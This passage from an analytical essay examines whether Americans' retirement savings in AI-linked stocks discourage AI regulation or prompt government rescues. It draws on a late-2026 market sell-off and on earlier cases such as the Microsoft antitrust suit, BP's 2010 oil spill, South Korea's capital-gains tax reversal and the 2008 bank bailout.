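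Her policy had not changed, although this wording sounds milder than stopping a "takeover". The moratorium she promised in October was already due to end once the legislature had acted, and *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes the same condition the day after the election, before the market fell. Her reassurances were also about business in Texas, not retirement accounts. Asked whether Elon Musk might move his companies out of the state, she answered that Texas could have a strong relationship with them "but on our terms". A threat to leave is the kind of pressure that Lindblom described, and it would exist even if no Texan owned shares.

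Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the new Senate majority, said on the day of the sell-off that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres would be one of his priorities. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report of 6 November, lists plans for bills on those costs, on independent testing of advanced AI systems and on companies' liability for harm. Representative Lori Trahan's deputy chief of staff said Trahan would pursue the testing and liability bills. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House science committee, spoke of "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

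The liability and electricity bills would mostly add costs, and only the testing requirement might delay new models, so none of these plans is an enforced slowdown. The plans were ready within a day of the sell-off, so they can hardly be a response to it. Their moderation might reflect savers' structural power, which can keep harsher options off the agenda, but Democrats may simply prefer moderate rules.

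In a Senate speech on 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency, which had no legal effect. In January he plans to reintroduce his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). The bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Republicans run that committee until January, so we can't infer from the delay whether the November sell-off scared Democrats. Two days after the speech, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described Democrats as still intent on acting.

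Public statements don't fully show whether anyone retreated. A committee can drop a clause from a draft before outsiders see it, and a senator can let a bill wait without explaining why. Democrats in Congress can also promise strict AI rules in 2027 without much risk of having to answer for the effect on share prices, because Trump can veto the rules and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, says they might get around a veto by adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has more power to act on her promise.

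### The rest of November

By 11 November the S&P 500 had regained nearly four-fifths of what it lost on the 5th and stood slightly higher than on the Friday before the election. The Associated Press' *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was* (2026) attributes much of that day's rise to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and had lost less money than analysts expected. Regulation was about as likely as it had been a week earlier, so the sell-off was probably at least partly an overreaction.

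Then the index fell for seven trading days in a row. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a board investigation into his relationship with a businesswoman alleged to have passed intelligence and advanced chips to China. Nvidia's shares lost 23% in the week of 16 November, even though the company had just reported quarterly revenue above $100 billion for the first time. *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the S&P 500's fall since its October record at more than 11%, or about $8 trillion, and also cites doubts about whether AI spending would pay off.

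On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang. Its shares rose 31.5% and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%, according to the Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). Two days later the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, briefly traded 20% below its record. Mr. Earth Rebirth notes that analysts blamed the drop on new tariffs, higher oil prices and inflation.

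The table compares each date with the close on 4 November. The levels for 4, 20 and 23 November are estimates from the reported percentage changes.

| Close | S&P 500 | Change since 4 November | Near-retiree's loss | Young worker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 7,692 | none | none | none |
| 5 November | 7,354 | −4.4% | $10,600 | $475 |
| 11 November | 7,619 | −0.9% | $2,300 | $100 |
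| 20 November | 6,960 | −9.5% | $22,900 | $1,000 |
| 23 November | 7,290 | −5.2% | $12,600 | $560 |

Trump kept blaming the election. Raw Story's *'It will only get worse'* (2026) reports that on 22 November he wrote that the market had lost more than $6 trillion since the Democrats' "rather strange 'win'". On 25 November he wrote that 401(k)s would be "BOOMING" if he had been on the ballot. By then his explanation was much weaker, because about nine-tenths of the fall between 4 and 20 November came after the 11th, when the index had almost recovered from the post-election sell-off. Investors still worried about regulation by Democrats, but they also worried about Huang's departure and the return on AI spending.

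Few savers would separate these causes, so a legislator who votes for an AI rule risks blame for any market fall that follows, as well as for the rule's own effect. With ordinary volatility, the S&P 500 falls by more than 3% in about one month in six. A rule that costs the near-retiree only $460 could therefore come shortly before an unrelated loss of $7,000 or more, and an opponent could blame the rule for both.

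### The five links

The episode confirms the first link for people like the near-retiree, who was down by nearly $23,000 at the worst close, but for most savers the losses were small. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, which the Associated Press reported on 6 November, sentiment likewise fell among people with the largest stock portfolios and improved among those with little or moderate wealth. Most of the interviews must have taken place before the sell-off, so the survey reflects October's weaker market and the election campaign rather than the events of 5 November.

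On the second link, the sell-off is the best evidence so far that the prospect of restraint can noticeably lower AI share prices. But investors mainly feared a limit on construction in the state with the most planned capacity. Safety rules seem to have worried them less. The Reuters report on mandatory testing and liability appeared on the morning of 6 November, and the Nasdaq rose 1.1% that day. A one-day rise after a crash is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that light rules hardly move prices.

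The third link remains mostly untested. Savers almost certainly heard about the loss, since NPR, the Associated Press and the president all connected it with retirement accounts. *Trump blames Democrats for stock market plunge after sweeping midterm victories* (Sinkewicz, 2026) gave Fox Business readers the same message. It is unclear whether savers accepted Trump's explanation. They had already voted when prices fell, and many of them wanted fewer data centres. To find out, a poll would have to ask people with large accounts whom they blamed, and ask again some months later, because anger over a loss that mostly disappeared within a week may not last until 2028.

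The evidence least supports the fourth link in the exposure argument. Abbott restricted data centres before the election, Hinojosa kept her moratorium after the market fell, and Schumer set out his plans on the day of the crash. These politicians had strong reasons to listen to voters who disliked data centres, and such voters were easier to count than angry savers. The same may not hold for safety rules, which don't address local complaints about noise and water. By early December the new Congress had not yet met, so its members had not had to vote on an AI bill, which is the choice the exposure argument is about.

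These events give some support to the fifth link, although nobody bailed out an AI company. Trump said that his intervention had been very important in persuading Nvidia's board to take Huang back. While the board was still investigating, his administration also assured the company that it saw no national security concerns. The 23 November rally returned about $10,000 to the near-retiree's account without any public money. The government went out of its way to help an AI company in a falling market, and put that help ahead of a possible security problem. But Trump already wanted AI companies to grow before their shares fell, so he might have done the same if Americans had kept their retirement savings in bonds. A House resolution against bailouts suggests that open financial support would meet more resistance.

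## Earlier cases where savers' losses were used against regulators

Several governments have had to decide whether to go ahead with a measure after hearing that it would hurt savers. If shares fall, savers complain and the government backs down, the complaints will seem to be the reason, even if the government had others.

Asking the same four questions of every case makes this mistake less likely: how much savers stood to lose, who brought up their losses, whether the government gave way, and what else could explain the result. The second question matters because a company under investigation has a strong incentive to talk about pensioners, whether or not pensioners are worried.

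### Microsoft, 1998 to 2001

In May 1998 the US Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. The judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found in November 1999 that Microsoft had monopoly power. Its shares fell only about 1% over the following week, and InvestmentNews' *Managers didn't toss stock out the Window* (1999) reports that large public pension funds kept their Microsoft stock.

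On Monday 3 April 2000, after settlement talks collapsed over the weekend, Microsoft's shares fell 14.5% and the Nasdaq fell 7.6%, according to The Washington Times (2000). That evening Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken the law. By 24 April, amid reports that the government wanted to split the company in two, Microsoft's shares had dropped to $66.60, 40% below their price a month earlier.

It is unclear how much of this the case caused. The Nasdaq had already fallen about 9% from its March high before 3 April, and Microsoft also issued a gloomy earnings forecast that spring. Even for 3 April alone, the result of an event study depends on which index represents the wider market. About half of Microsoft's fall was abnormal when measured against the Nasdaq with a β of 1, but all of it was when measured against the Dow, which rose that day. In Computerworld New Zealand's *Microsoft ruling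 sends Nasdaq wild ride*, Sam Stovall, a strategist at Standard & Poor's, called the ruling one of many reasons for the selling.

The Washington Times estimated that some 80 million people who owned Microsoft directly or through funds had lost $150 billion or more since 3 April. That is about $1,900 each on average, but the typical investor lost much less because a few people own most of the shares. New Jersey's public pension fund had $1.8 billion of its $76 billion in Microsoft, its largest holding. A saver with $100,000 invested in the same proportions would have had about $2,400 in Microsoft and lost about $960 of it.

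Stephen Soukup, an analyst at Prudential Securities, told the newspaper that the White House had to worry about "stock vigilantes", people who get upset when the government acts and their 401(k)s immediately drop. Hera Lee's version of the exposure argument, made 26 years later, is similar. Tom Hazlett, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, predicted that the fall would hurt the party in power.

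The National Taxpayers Union, an anti-tax group, estimated that public pension funds in eight of the states suing Microsoft had lost $38.6 billion. *Bill Sends In The Troops* (Grimaldi, 2000) reported that Microsoft had given the group more than $215,000.

The estimate is also implausible. Microsoft, with roughly 5.25 billion shares, lost about $240 billion in value between 23 March and 24 April. To lose $38.6 billion of that, the eight states' funds would have had to own about a sixth of the company. The estimated loss averages $4.8 billion a state, more than twice New Jersey's entire holding in Microsoft. Either the group included losses on other shares or it greatly overestimated what the funds owned.

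Microsoft also organised its supporters directly. Common Cause's *The Microsoft Playbook* (2000) describes a network of more than 100,000 customers, retailers and shareholders, with a website that encouraged them to email their elected officials. In 2001 a group that Microsoft partly funded wrote letters to state attorneys general for members of the public to sign. The Seattle Times' *Microsoft lobbying campaign backfires; even dead people write in support of firm* (2001) quotes the repeated sentences that showed the letters were coordinated. They are about competition, innovation and excess regulation, and none mentions savings, so even Microsoft's allies did not rely mainly on savers' losses.

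The government pressed its case against Microsoft even while those losses were in the news. On 25 April 2000 Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers and the president's economic advisers called in Joel Klein, the head of the antitrust division, for a briefing. Analysts took the meeting as a sign of concern about the market. Three days later the Justice Department asked the court to break up the company, and Jackson ordered the break-up on 7 June, five months before a presidential election.

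In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but threw out the break-up order. *No Microsoft breakup* (Richtmyer, 2001) reported that in September the Justice Department, now under President George W. Bush, announced it would not seek a break-up again. In its announcement, the department said it wanted quick and certain relief for consumers and did not mention shareholders. In November it settled for limits on Microsoft's conduct. Nine states joined the settlement and nine others continued the case, although their residents owned Microsoft shares too.

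The appeals court's decision and the change of president are enough to explain the retreat without savers' losses. Bush had already said he feared a break-up in February 2000, before the shares fell. Microsoft was also popular. Schneider (2000), in *High-Tech Queries, Slow-Mo Answers*, cites two polls in which most Americans opposed a break-up, and explains that they weren't sure the company had done anything bad. Microsoft gave generously to both parties, though its opponents reported spending more than twice as much on lobbying (Deseret News, *Microsoft shelling out dough for lobby effort*).

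Fear of voters may have had some effect on what politicians said. In a May 2000 memo, Craig Smith, Al Gore's former campaign manager, warned the Democratic Party's chairman that any talk of breaking up Microsoft could leave the party open to attack in the election. Gore, then running for president, declined to comment on Jackson's order. But Smith had not told the party that he was a paid consultant to a group that Microsoft helped fund. In the parts of the memo that Grimaldi quotes, Smith warns against seeming to regulate the technology industry and doesn't mention retirement accounts.

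Some savers did blame the government. In a public comment on the settlement, printed in the Federal Register (2002), a self-described middle-class worker wrote that ever since the Justice Department had "abused" Microsoft, "I have had my retirement portfolio abused also". This is the reaction that the third link of the exposure argument requires. But it was one of more than 30,000 comments, and CCIA (2002), a trade group that included Microsoft's rivals, counted over 15,000 people who disliked the settlement.

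### BP, 2010

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, the British oil company responsible for the well, lost nearly half its market value in the following months. In June American politicians, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Senator Chuck Schumer, demanded that BP stop paying dividends until it had dealt with the damage.

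About 18 million Britons held BP shares in some form, many through pension funds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As BP sinks Britons worry* (2010). Estimates of how much those funds depended on BP vary widely. Oil Change International's *Swords sharpen for Hayward dividend becomes the key issue* says BP paid £1 in every £6 of the dividends they received, while The Week's *Why Britain is defending BP* puts it at £1 in every £7. An article archived by News Sniffer says BP provided about 7% of pension funds' annual income, though its shares made up only about 1.5% of UK pension money.

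The lower figures are compatible with the higher ones because pension funds also receive interest and rent, and because BP paid unusually large dividends relative to its share price. But the 1.5% figure is the best guide to what savers could lose. Someone with £50,000 in a typical fund had about £750 in BP and lost up to £375 when the shares halved. Members of defined-benefit plans, which were still common in Britain, lost nothing directly unless their employer failed.

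British commentators described a much worse threat to pensions. One warned, in a press report copied by Polson (2010), that if BP went "down the pan", people's pension pots would go with it. A fund manager asked what right President Obama had to decide whether British pension funds received a dividend. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, said the funds' exposure to BP made the attacks on the company "a matter of national concern". DW's *UK pensions' worries as BP hammered over oil spill* (2010) reports that the prime minister, David Cameron, was under pressure to ask Obama to tone down his criticism.

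The US government kept pressing BP. After a meeting at the White House on 16 June, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for people and businesses harmed by the spill, and cancelled its dividends for the rest of the year. If BP supplied 7% of pension funds' income, the three cancelled quarterly payments cost them about 5% of a year's income. An American shareholder later sued, arguing that BP had chosen "political expediency" over its duty to pay, according to the Southeast Texas Record.

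The savers with the most to lose could not vote in American elections, unlike people on the Gulf coast, who had lost jobs and businesses to a spill that was on television every night. Voters would have punished Obama far more for sparing BP than for hurting its shareholders. BP was also profitable enough that the government could demand a large sum without much risk of bankrupting it.

American savers owned BP too. According to Columbia Journalism Review, American shareholders held 39% of the company and British shareholders 40%, and the owners included CalPERS, California's public pension fund. But the United States had five times as many people as Britain, so the average American had about a fifth as much at stake. BP was also a small part of the large American stock market, so few Americans would have noticed its effect on their pensions.

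AI regulation outside the United States could follow the same pattern. If the European Commission restricted an American AI company, much of the loss would fall on American savers, who have no vote in Europe. They could only press their own government to object, as British politicians pressed Cameron. European savers with global funds would lose money too, but usually less than Americans with the same amount in stocks, because global funds also hold companies from other countries.

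### South Korea, 2025

The South Korean case is less like AI regulation than the other cases because it involves a tax on investors. At the end of July 2025, President Lee Jae Myung's government proposed applying the capital gains tax on shares to more investors. At the time, only people with at least 5 billion won (about $3.6 million) in a single company's stock had to pay it. The proposal would lower the threshold to 1 billion won, with rates of 20% to 30% on gains.

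The next day, 1 August, the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell 3.9%. Bloomberg's *South Korea Scraps Capital Gains Tax Plans After Retail Backlash* (2025) attributes the sell-off to the proposal, although President Trump had also announced new tariffs on dozens of countries just before it. The index regained 0.9% on the next trading day.

Very few people would have had to pay the tax. Daum's *Tax reform plan triggers dilemma between market momentum and fiscal expansion* reports that about 23,600 people, fewer than one South Korean in 2,000, held more than 1 billion won of a single stock at the end of 2023. Because the tax depended on year-end holdings, these shareholders could avoid it by selling in December and buying back later. Ordinary investors worried that if many of them did so at once, prices would fall for everyone.

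An earlier dispute suggests this fear was reasonable. In 2020 the government planned to lower the threshold to 300 million won, which would have applied to another 80,861 holdings. Asia Business Daily's *Government Sticks to Lowering Major Shareholder Requirements* puts their value at 41.6 trillion won, about 10% of the shares individuals owned. A small group of sellers could therefore move the market, at least for a few weeks. The Finance Ministry replied in 2025 that the threshold had little effect on share prices, noting that they had risen after it tightened the rules in 2017, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea President Lee Jae Myung rolls back Yoon-era tax cuts*.

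This time, investors themselves complained about their losses. They started a petition to parliament, where 50,000 signatures are enough to send a proposal to a committee. On 4 August, one trading day after the fall, the leader of the president's own party told staff to draft alternatives. On 11 September the president said there was no need to insist on the change, and on 15 September Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol confirmed that the threshold would stay at 5 billion won. Bloomberg calls the decision the president's first major policy reversal since he took office in June, and describes retail investors as a large part of his core support.

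This is the clearest example of a government giving way to shareholders, but continuing losses were not the reason. The Kospi had recovered and reached a record by the day of the reversal, according to The Star's *South Korea makes U-turn on threshold for stock capital gains levy* (2025). The president had campaigned on a promise to lift the index to 5,000, and he admitted on 11 September that people saw the tax as a test of whether he meant it. A politician who tells voters to judge him by share prices has less freedom to upset the market. Trump has put himself in a similar position by telling Americans to check their 401(k)s before they voted.

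The reversal was also easy because the government only had to keep the existing rule, and there was no injured group to object, as there would have been on the Gulf coast. The government had also dropped a similar plan in November 2020, after more than 100,000 people signed a petition and both main parties asked for a delay. Two reversals on the same tax under different presidents suggest that the pressure did not depend on one leader's promise.

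Unlike most American savers, South Korean retail investors pick shares and follow prices, so they knew about the proposal and could organise against it within days. In that respect, they are more like the participants in the Israeli and English experiments than the holders of default 401(k) accounts.

### Fossil fuels and pensions

Opponents of climate policy and of taxes on oil companies have argued for decades that these measures would hurt savers. Sonecon, an American economic consultancy, made this argument against the Windfall Profits Rebate Act of 2005, which Congress never passed. It said savers and retirees would bear much of the cost of the tax because retirement accounts and pension funds held more than 40% of the shares in US oil and gas companies.

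The 40% shows how savers as a group would share the loss with other owners, but not how much any one saver would lose. *Potential pension fund losses should not deter high-income countries from bold climate action* (Semieniuk, Chancel and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Joule*) addresses this by tracing the losses from climate policy to people at different levels of wealth.

They began with more than 40,000 oil and gas fields and estimated the profits that owners would lose if investors suddenly came to expect a world with about 2°C of warming. Economists call investments that lose their value in this way *stranded assets*. Using company ownership records, the researchers followed the losses through shares and funds to the countries where the final owners lived. Then they divided each country's total between groups:

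group's loss = country's loss × group's financial assets ÷ all households' financial assets

Financial assets here exclude bank deposits, which a fall in oil shares does not affect. The formula assumes that poor and rich households hold the same share of their investments in oil and gas, which is a fair approximation for people who own index funds.

Americans would lose about $350 billion and Europeans about $200 billion. The table shows the American losses. Per-adult figures are each group's loss divided by its share of roughly 250 million adults.

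| US wealth group | Share of the loss | Loss per adult | Average net worth per adult | Loss as a share of net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | 3.5% | $100 | $2,000 | 5% |
| Next 40% | 29% | $1,000 | $275,000 | 0.4% |
| Next 9% | 32% | $5,000 | $1.6 million | 0.3% |
| Richest 1% | 35% | $49,000 | $13.8 million | 0.4% |

The poorest half would lose the largest share of their wealth, but only because they have so little. The government could repay them in full for about $12 billion, less than Germany spent rescuing the energy company Uniper in 2022. Semieniuk and colleagues conclude that pension losses are not a good reason to delay climate policy, since governments can cheaply compensate everyone the losses would really hurt.

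The researchers also tested the assumption about portfolios by supposing that poorer households hold proportionally more oil and gas than richer ones. The poorest half's share of the American loss then rises to 7%, but the richest tenth still bears 54%. If investors instead came to expect only 1.5°C of warming, the total American loss would rise to about $470 billion. Pensions in France, Germany and Italy mostly do not depend on financial markets, so the poorer half of the population there would lose a smaller share of its wealth than in the United States or Britain.

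These estimates leave out lost wages in the oil industry and losses at companies that use fossil fuels. They also count only profits expected over the next 15 years, because later ones contribute little to today's share prices. Studies that value all the oil and gas that must stay in the ground reach much larger totals. Some people also have far more at stake than the $100 average, such as a retired oil worker who kept most of a 401(k) in the employer's shares.

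By the same method, compensating households for a severe AI rule would be much more expensive, because AI-linked stocks are worth much more than the oil and gas profits in the study. The ten largest companies make up about 40% of an index worth nearly $70 trillion. Suppose American households own three-quarters of these companies' shares, divided among them as in the table. A rule that cost each company $1 billion a year would cost households about $100 billion in total, and the government could compensate the poorest half for under $4 billion. A lasting cut in growth, which would lower share prices by 28%, would cost households about $5.9 trillion. Compensating the poorest half would then take about $200 billion, and compensating the poorest 90% would take almost $2 trillion.

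Repaying the poorest half would also miss the savers who matter most to the exposure argument. The near-retiree with $96,500 in the ten largest companies has well above the median wealth and would receive nothing. Governments could instead base compensation on age or retirement balance, but people in their fifties would have to believe the promise before the rule passed.

It is hard to say whether governments have weakened climate policy to protect pensions. Semieniuk and colleagues describe this as a danger but do not test whether it has happened. Governments have had other reasons to move slowly on climate policy, including energy prices, jobs in oil-producing regions and, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the need to replace Russian gas. The researchers expect lobbying by wealthy fossil-fuel investors to be the main political obstacle once a government has compensated poorer savers.

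### When the pressure worked

| | Microsoft | BP | South Korea | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How exposed were savers? | About 2% of New Jersey's pension fund | About 1.5% of UK pension money | 23,600 people directly, all shareholders if those people sold | About $100 per adult in the poorer half of the US |
| Who raised their losses? | Analysts and groups that Microsoft funded | British politicians and fund managers | Retail investors | Opponents of climate policy and oil taxes |
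| Did the government give way? | Not in 2000; it dropped the break-up in 2001 | No | Yes, within seven weeks | Unclear |
| What else explains the result? | An appeals court, a new president, Microsoft's popularity | Visible damage to American voters | The president's promise to raise share prices | Lobbying, jobs and energy prices |

The US government went ahead even though BP's shares halved, while South Korea's government reversed its policy after a 3.9% fall that the market soon made up, so the size of the loss does not explain the difference. South Korea's case differs because the people complaining were attentive investors who had helped elect the government making the decision. Dropping the proposal did that government little harm, and nobody on the other side was angry enough to stop the reversal.

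An AI rule could resemble any of these cases, depending on how it came about. After a serious accident, a legislator would face victims as well as shareholders, as Obama did. Prosecutors and judges handle antitrust suits, and a falling share price is less likely to frighten them than it is to frighten a candidate, though a new administration can still settle a suit. A bill that Congress considers when there has been no recent disaster and few voters are demanding it is the most likely to fail as the South Korean tax did. For that to happen, though, savers would probably also have to pay as much attention as South Korea's retail investors did.

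### Cases that nobody remembers

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. They are also not a random sample, because cases are easier to find when someone raised savers' losses at the time. When a rule lowers share prices and nobody mentions pensions, historians have no reason to connect it with retirement savings. The American export restrictions that Crosignani and colleagues studied cost the affected suppliers about $130 billion, not far from the $150 billion in the Microsoft case, but never became a famous dispute about retirement savings.

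Studying only the cases where opponents brought up savers' losses can make the political pressure look stronger than it is. Suppose 100 rules would each lower share prices. Opponents bring up savers in 20 cases, and the government drops ten of those rules. These look like ten victories for savers. But if the government also dropped 40 of the other 80 rules, it dropped half either way, and bringing up savers made no difference.

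The bias can also run in the opposite direction. When officials are too worried about savers to propose a rule, no share price falls and nobody petitions. A collection of public disputes therefore includes only cases in which the government was willing to risk a fight, and it may overrepresent governments that stood firm.

A better sample would start with measures chosen for some other reason, such as every major US antitrust case or federal rule since 2000 that singled out one of the 50 largest listed companies. For each one, a researcher could estimate the effect on share prices, search hearings and newspapers for mentions of pensions or 401(k)s, and record what the government did. Comparing measures that had similar effects on share prices, with and without such mentions, would test whether citing savers' losses influenced the government's decision. The test would not be conclusive, because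 lobbyists may save the argument for fights they already expect to win. To find rules that never reached the public, the researcher would need early drafts and private advice, like Craig Smith's memo to the Democrats.

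## Pressure to support AI firms in a crash

The fifth link in the exposure argument is what governments do after share prices fall. Savers' losses would be too large for a government to repay. On the figures used earlier, a 30% fall in the ten largest companies would cost American households about $6.3 trillion, nine times the $700 billion that Congress approved for the bank rescue of 2008. Governments would instead have to help savers by supporting share prices, and only some kinds of support do that well.

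### Who gains from each form of support

In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the American anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, Matthew Scherer uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. Overt bailouts include share purchases and loan guarantees, while covert ones include relief from taxes or other legal obligations. By that definition, a government that suspended a safety rule or dropped an antitrust case to calm investors would be giving AI firms a covert bailout, at no cost to the budget.

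Who gains from government support also depends on whether the company can pay its debts. Suppose a data-centre company has borrowed $80 billion, and after a crash its buildings and chips are worth only $60 billion. In bankruptcy the lenders recover at most $60 billion and the shareholders get nothing. If the government gives the company $10 billion, the lenders recover at most $70 billion. All of the first $20 billion of help goes to the lenders. At a company like Microsoft, whose assets far exceed its debts, almost all the benefit of a tax cut would go to shareholders.

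| Form of support | Who gains most | What a saver in an index fund gets |
|---|---|---|
| Government buys new shares | Lenders, if the company is close to failing | A smaller part of a company that survives |
| Loan guarantee | Lenders, and the owners while the company survives | Some benefit from cheaper borrowing, but none if the shares become worthless |
| Government contract | The company that wins it | Very little, unless the contract is huge |
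| Tax relief | Companies with taxable profits | A real gain, since most of the largest listed companies are profitable |
| Lower interest rates | Borrowers, and owners of shares and bonds | The most direct gain, across the whole portfolio |

The rescues of 2008 and 2009 show how little shareholders may get when the government takes a stake in a company. The US government took 79.9% of the insurer AIG and took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Ordinary shareholders in the two mortgage companies lost almost everything, although the companies' main lenders lost nothing. General Motors survived, but its old shares became worthless.

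A government stake in a healthier company can be better for savers. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of promised funding into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It paid less than the market price, at the expense of existing shareholders, but the shares rose, probably because investors thought the government would be reluctant to let Intel fail.

Government contracts are mostly too small to affect retirement accounts. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than Nvidia now sells in five hours. Such contracts matter more to the founders of a young company, who get the revenue without giving up any ownership.

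Founders and private investors would also gain most from a rescue of a company with no listed shares, because index funds can't own it. Savers would gain only through its listed partners. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI. Keeping OpenAI in business would have protected some of Microsoft's future sales.

Lower interest rates would do the most for savers. In the earlier example of an AI company with fast-growing profits, cutting the return investors require from 10% to 9.5% raises the company's value by about 10%. A rise of that size would give the near-retiree with $96,500 in the ten largest companies roughly $10,000. But a central bank sets short-term rates, and the return investors require on shares may not follow, especially when a crash has just frightened them.

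### Middle-class wealth and the 2008 votes

The best evidence that household wealth leads to rescues comes from banking. In *The Wealth Effect* (2019), the political scientists Jeffrey Chwieroth and Andrew Walter compare responses to banking crises in many democracies over two centuries, with detailed studies of Britain, Brazil and the United States. Few nineteenth-century voters had much wealth to lose. As houses, pensions and other assets spread to the middle class, voters came to expect the government to protect their wealth. Chwieroth and Walter find that rescues became more extensive and expensive as a result.

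The political aftermath of banking crises has become more turbulent, and modern governments have often lost office even after spending heavily on a rescue. A politician might therefore support AI firms in a crash to limit the damage, without expecting to win votes.

Over the same two centuries, governments also acquired central banks and much larger budgets, and banks grew enormously, so it is hard to separate the effects of these changes from those of the spread of wealth. Savers also expect a bank deposit to be safe, while most people who own shares know that prices can fall. The findings show that voters can come to see protecting their wealth as the government's job, but not that they already think this about AI-linked stocks.

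The American bank rescue of 2008 came closer to testing whether a fall in share prices sways legislators. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the $700 billion plan by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8%, its worst day since the crash of October 1987. The same fall today would cost the near-retiree about $21,200. The Senate passed a revised bill two days later, and the House approved it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171. Fifty-seven members who had voted against the first bill voted for the second.

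Calls to congressional offices had run heavily against the plan but became more mixed after the market fell, according to press reports at the time. This fits the exposure argument well, but the second bill also contained about $150 billion in tax breaks and raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000, which gave members other reasons to switch. Companies were finding it hard to borrow, so members could have been worried about local jobs rather than 401(k)s. Members who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were also more likely to support the rescue, according to a 2010 study by the economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi.

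If members switched their votes to protect retirement accounts, the bill did not achieve that. The S&P 500 fell 1.4% on 3 October, the day the bill passed, and another 18% the following week. By March 2009 it was 38% below its 3 October level. The money went mainly into banks. Their collapse would probably have made savers' losses worse, but rescuing them could not keep share prices up during a deep recession.

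### The central bank's response to falling stocks

The Federal Reserve can act faster than Congress, and its officials don't face voters. In *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that since the mid-1990s, falls in the stock market have predicted interest-rate cuts. (A put is a contract that lets an investor sell at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall.) They also searched the records of the Fed's meetings for references to the stock market, and found that officials worried mainly that a fall would reduce households' wealth and therefore their spending. Officials knew that cutting rates after a crash might encourage investors to take more risk, but this does not seem to have influenced their decisions much.

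Other research suggests that American households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for every dollar of stock wealth they lose. At that rate, a loss of $6.3 trillion would reduce yearly spending by around $200 billion, or 0.6% of national income. That is enough to concern a central bank, however few voters own shares. If the richest tenth own most of the stock, they will make most of the cuts. The objection that most savers own too little stock to care is therefore weaker here than it is for effects that depend on elections.

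But the Fed also has to control inflation. In 2022 it raised rates by more than four percentage points while the S&P 500 fell 19%. In *Kevin Warsh's Expected Rate Hike Is a Warning to Retirees*, Liverance (2026) counts 14 times since 2000 that the Fed raised rates while the market was falling.

The Fed seemed likely to raise interest rates in December 2026 despite a fall in stock prices. It had already raised them in September, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reports that almost all officials at its October meeting thought another increase would probably be appropriate in December. Traders still put the odds of an increase on 9 December at about 92% after the November sell-off had taken more than 10% off the S&P 500, according to Ehsan's *This Stock Market Selloff Could Block the Fed’s Rate Hikes* (2026).

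Traders did lower their expectations for later interest rates. The yield on two-year government bonds, which depends heavily on expected Fed rates, fell from 4.88% to 4.63% in the week to 20 November. Peter Boockvar, an investment manager whom Ehsan cites, doubted that the Fed could keep raising rates after December if the sell-off continued. So savers can expect some help from the Fed, but less when inflation is high.

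The president could try to change that. *Kevin Warsh, an angry Trump and Jerome Powell Déjà vu* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Trump's anger at the September rate increase, the first under a chairman only four months into the job. But Trump had been demanding lower rates since 2025, including when shares were at record highs, so his demands are poor evidence that savers' losses motivated him.

### After the dot-com crash

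When internet stocks collapsed in 2000, the government did not rescue the companies. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the S&P 500 fell 49%. Online retailers such as Pets.com and Webvan closed, and telecom companies that had borrowed billions to lay fibre-optic cable went bankrupt. The Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, but share prices kept falling for most of the following year.

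Congress did rescue other companies. Eleven days after the September 2001 attacks, the president signed a law giving airlines $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Airlines employed people in every state, and the attacks were not their fault. Scherer's history of American bailouts identifies the same two kinds of argument, that the company is important and that it deserves help. Internet companies that had spent investors' money on unprofitable businesses could make neither argument convincingly.

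In 2002, savers' losses led to more regulation. The energy company Enron had gone bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its employees had kept roughly 60% of their 401(k) money in Enron shares and lost more than $1 billion. In April 2002 the House passed a fairly mild accounting bill. On 25 June the telecom company WorldCom admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. A month later Congress approved a much tougher law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. It set up a new regulator for auditors and made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts.

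Many companies complained about the cost of the law, and economists who ran event studies disagree about whether it raised or lowered share prices. But it was hard for legislators to oppose it on the grounds that it would hurt people's 401(k)s, because fraud had just emptied some of them. The Enron scandal also influenced the Pension Protection Act of 2006, which gave many workers the right to move their retirement savings out of their employer's shares.

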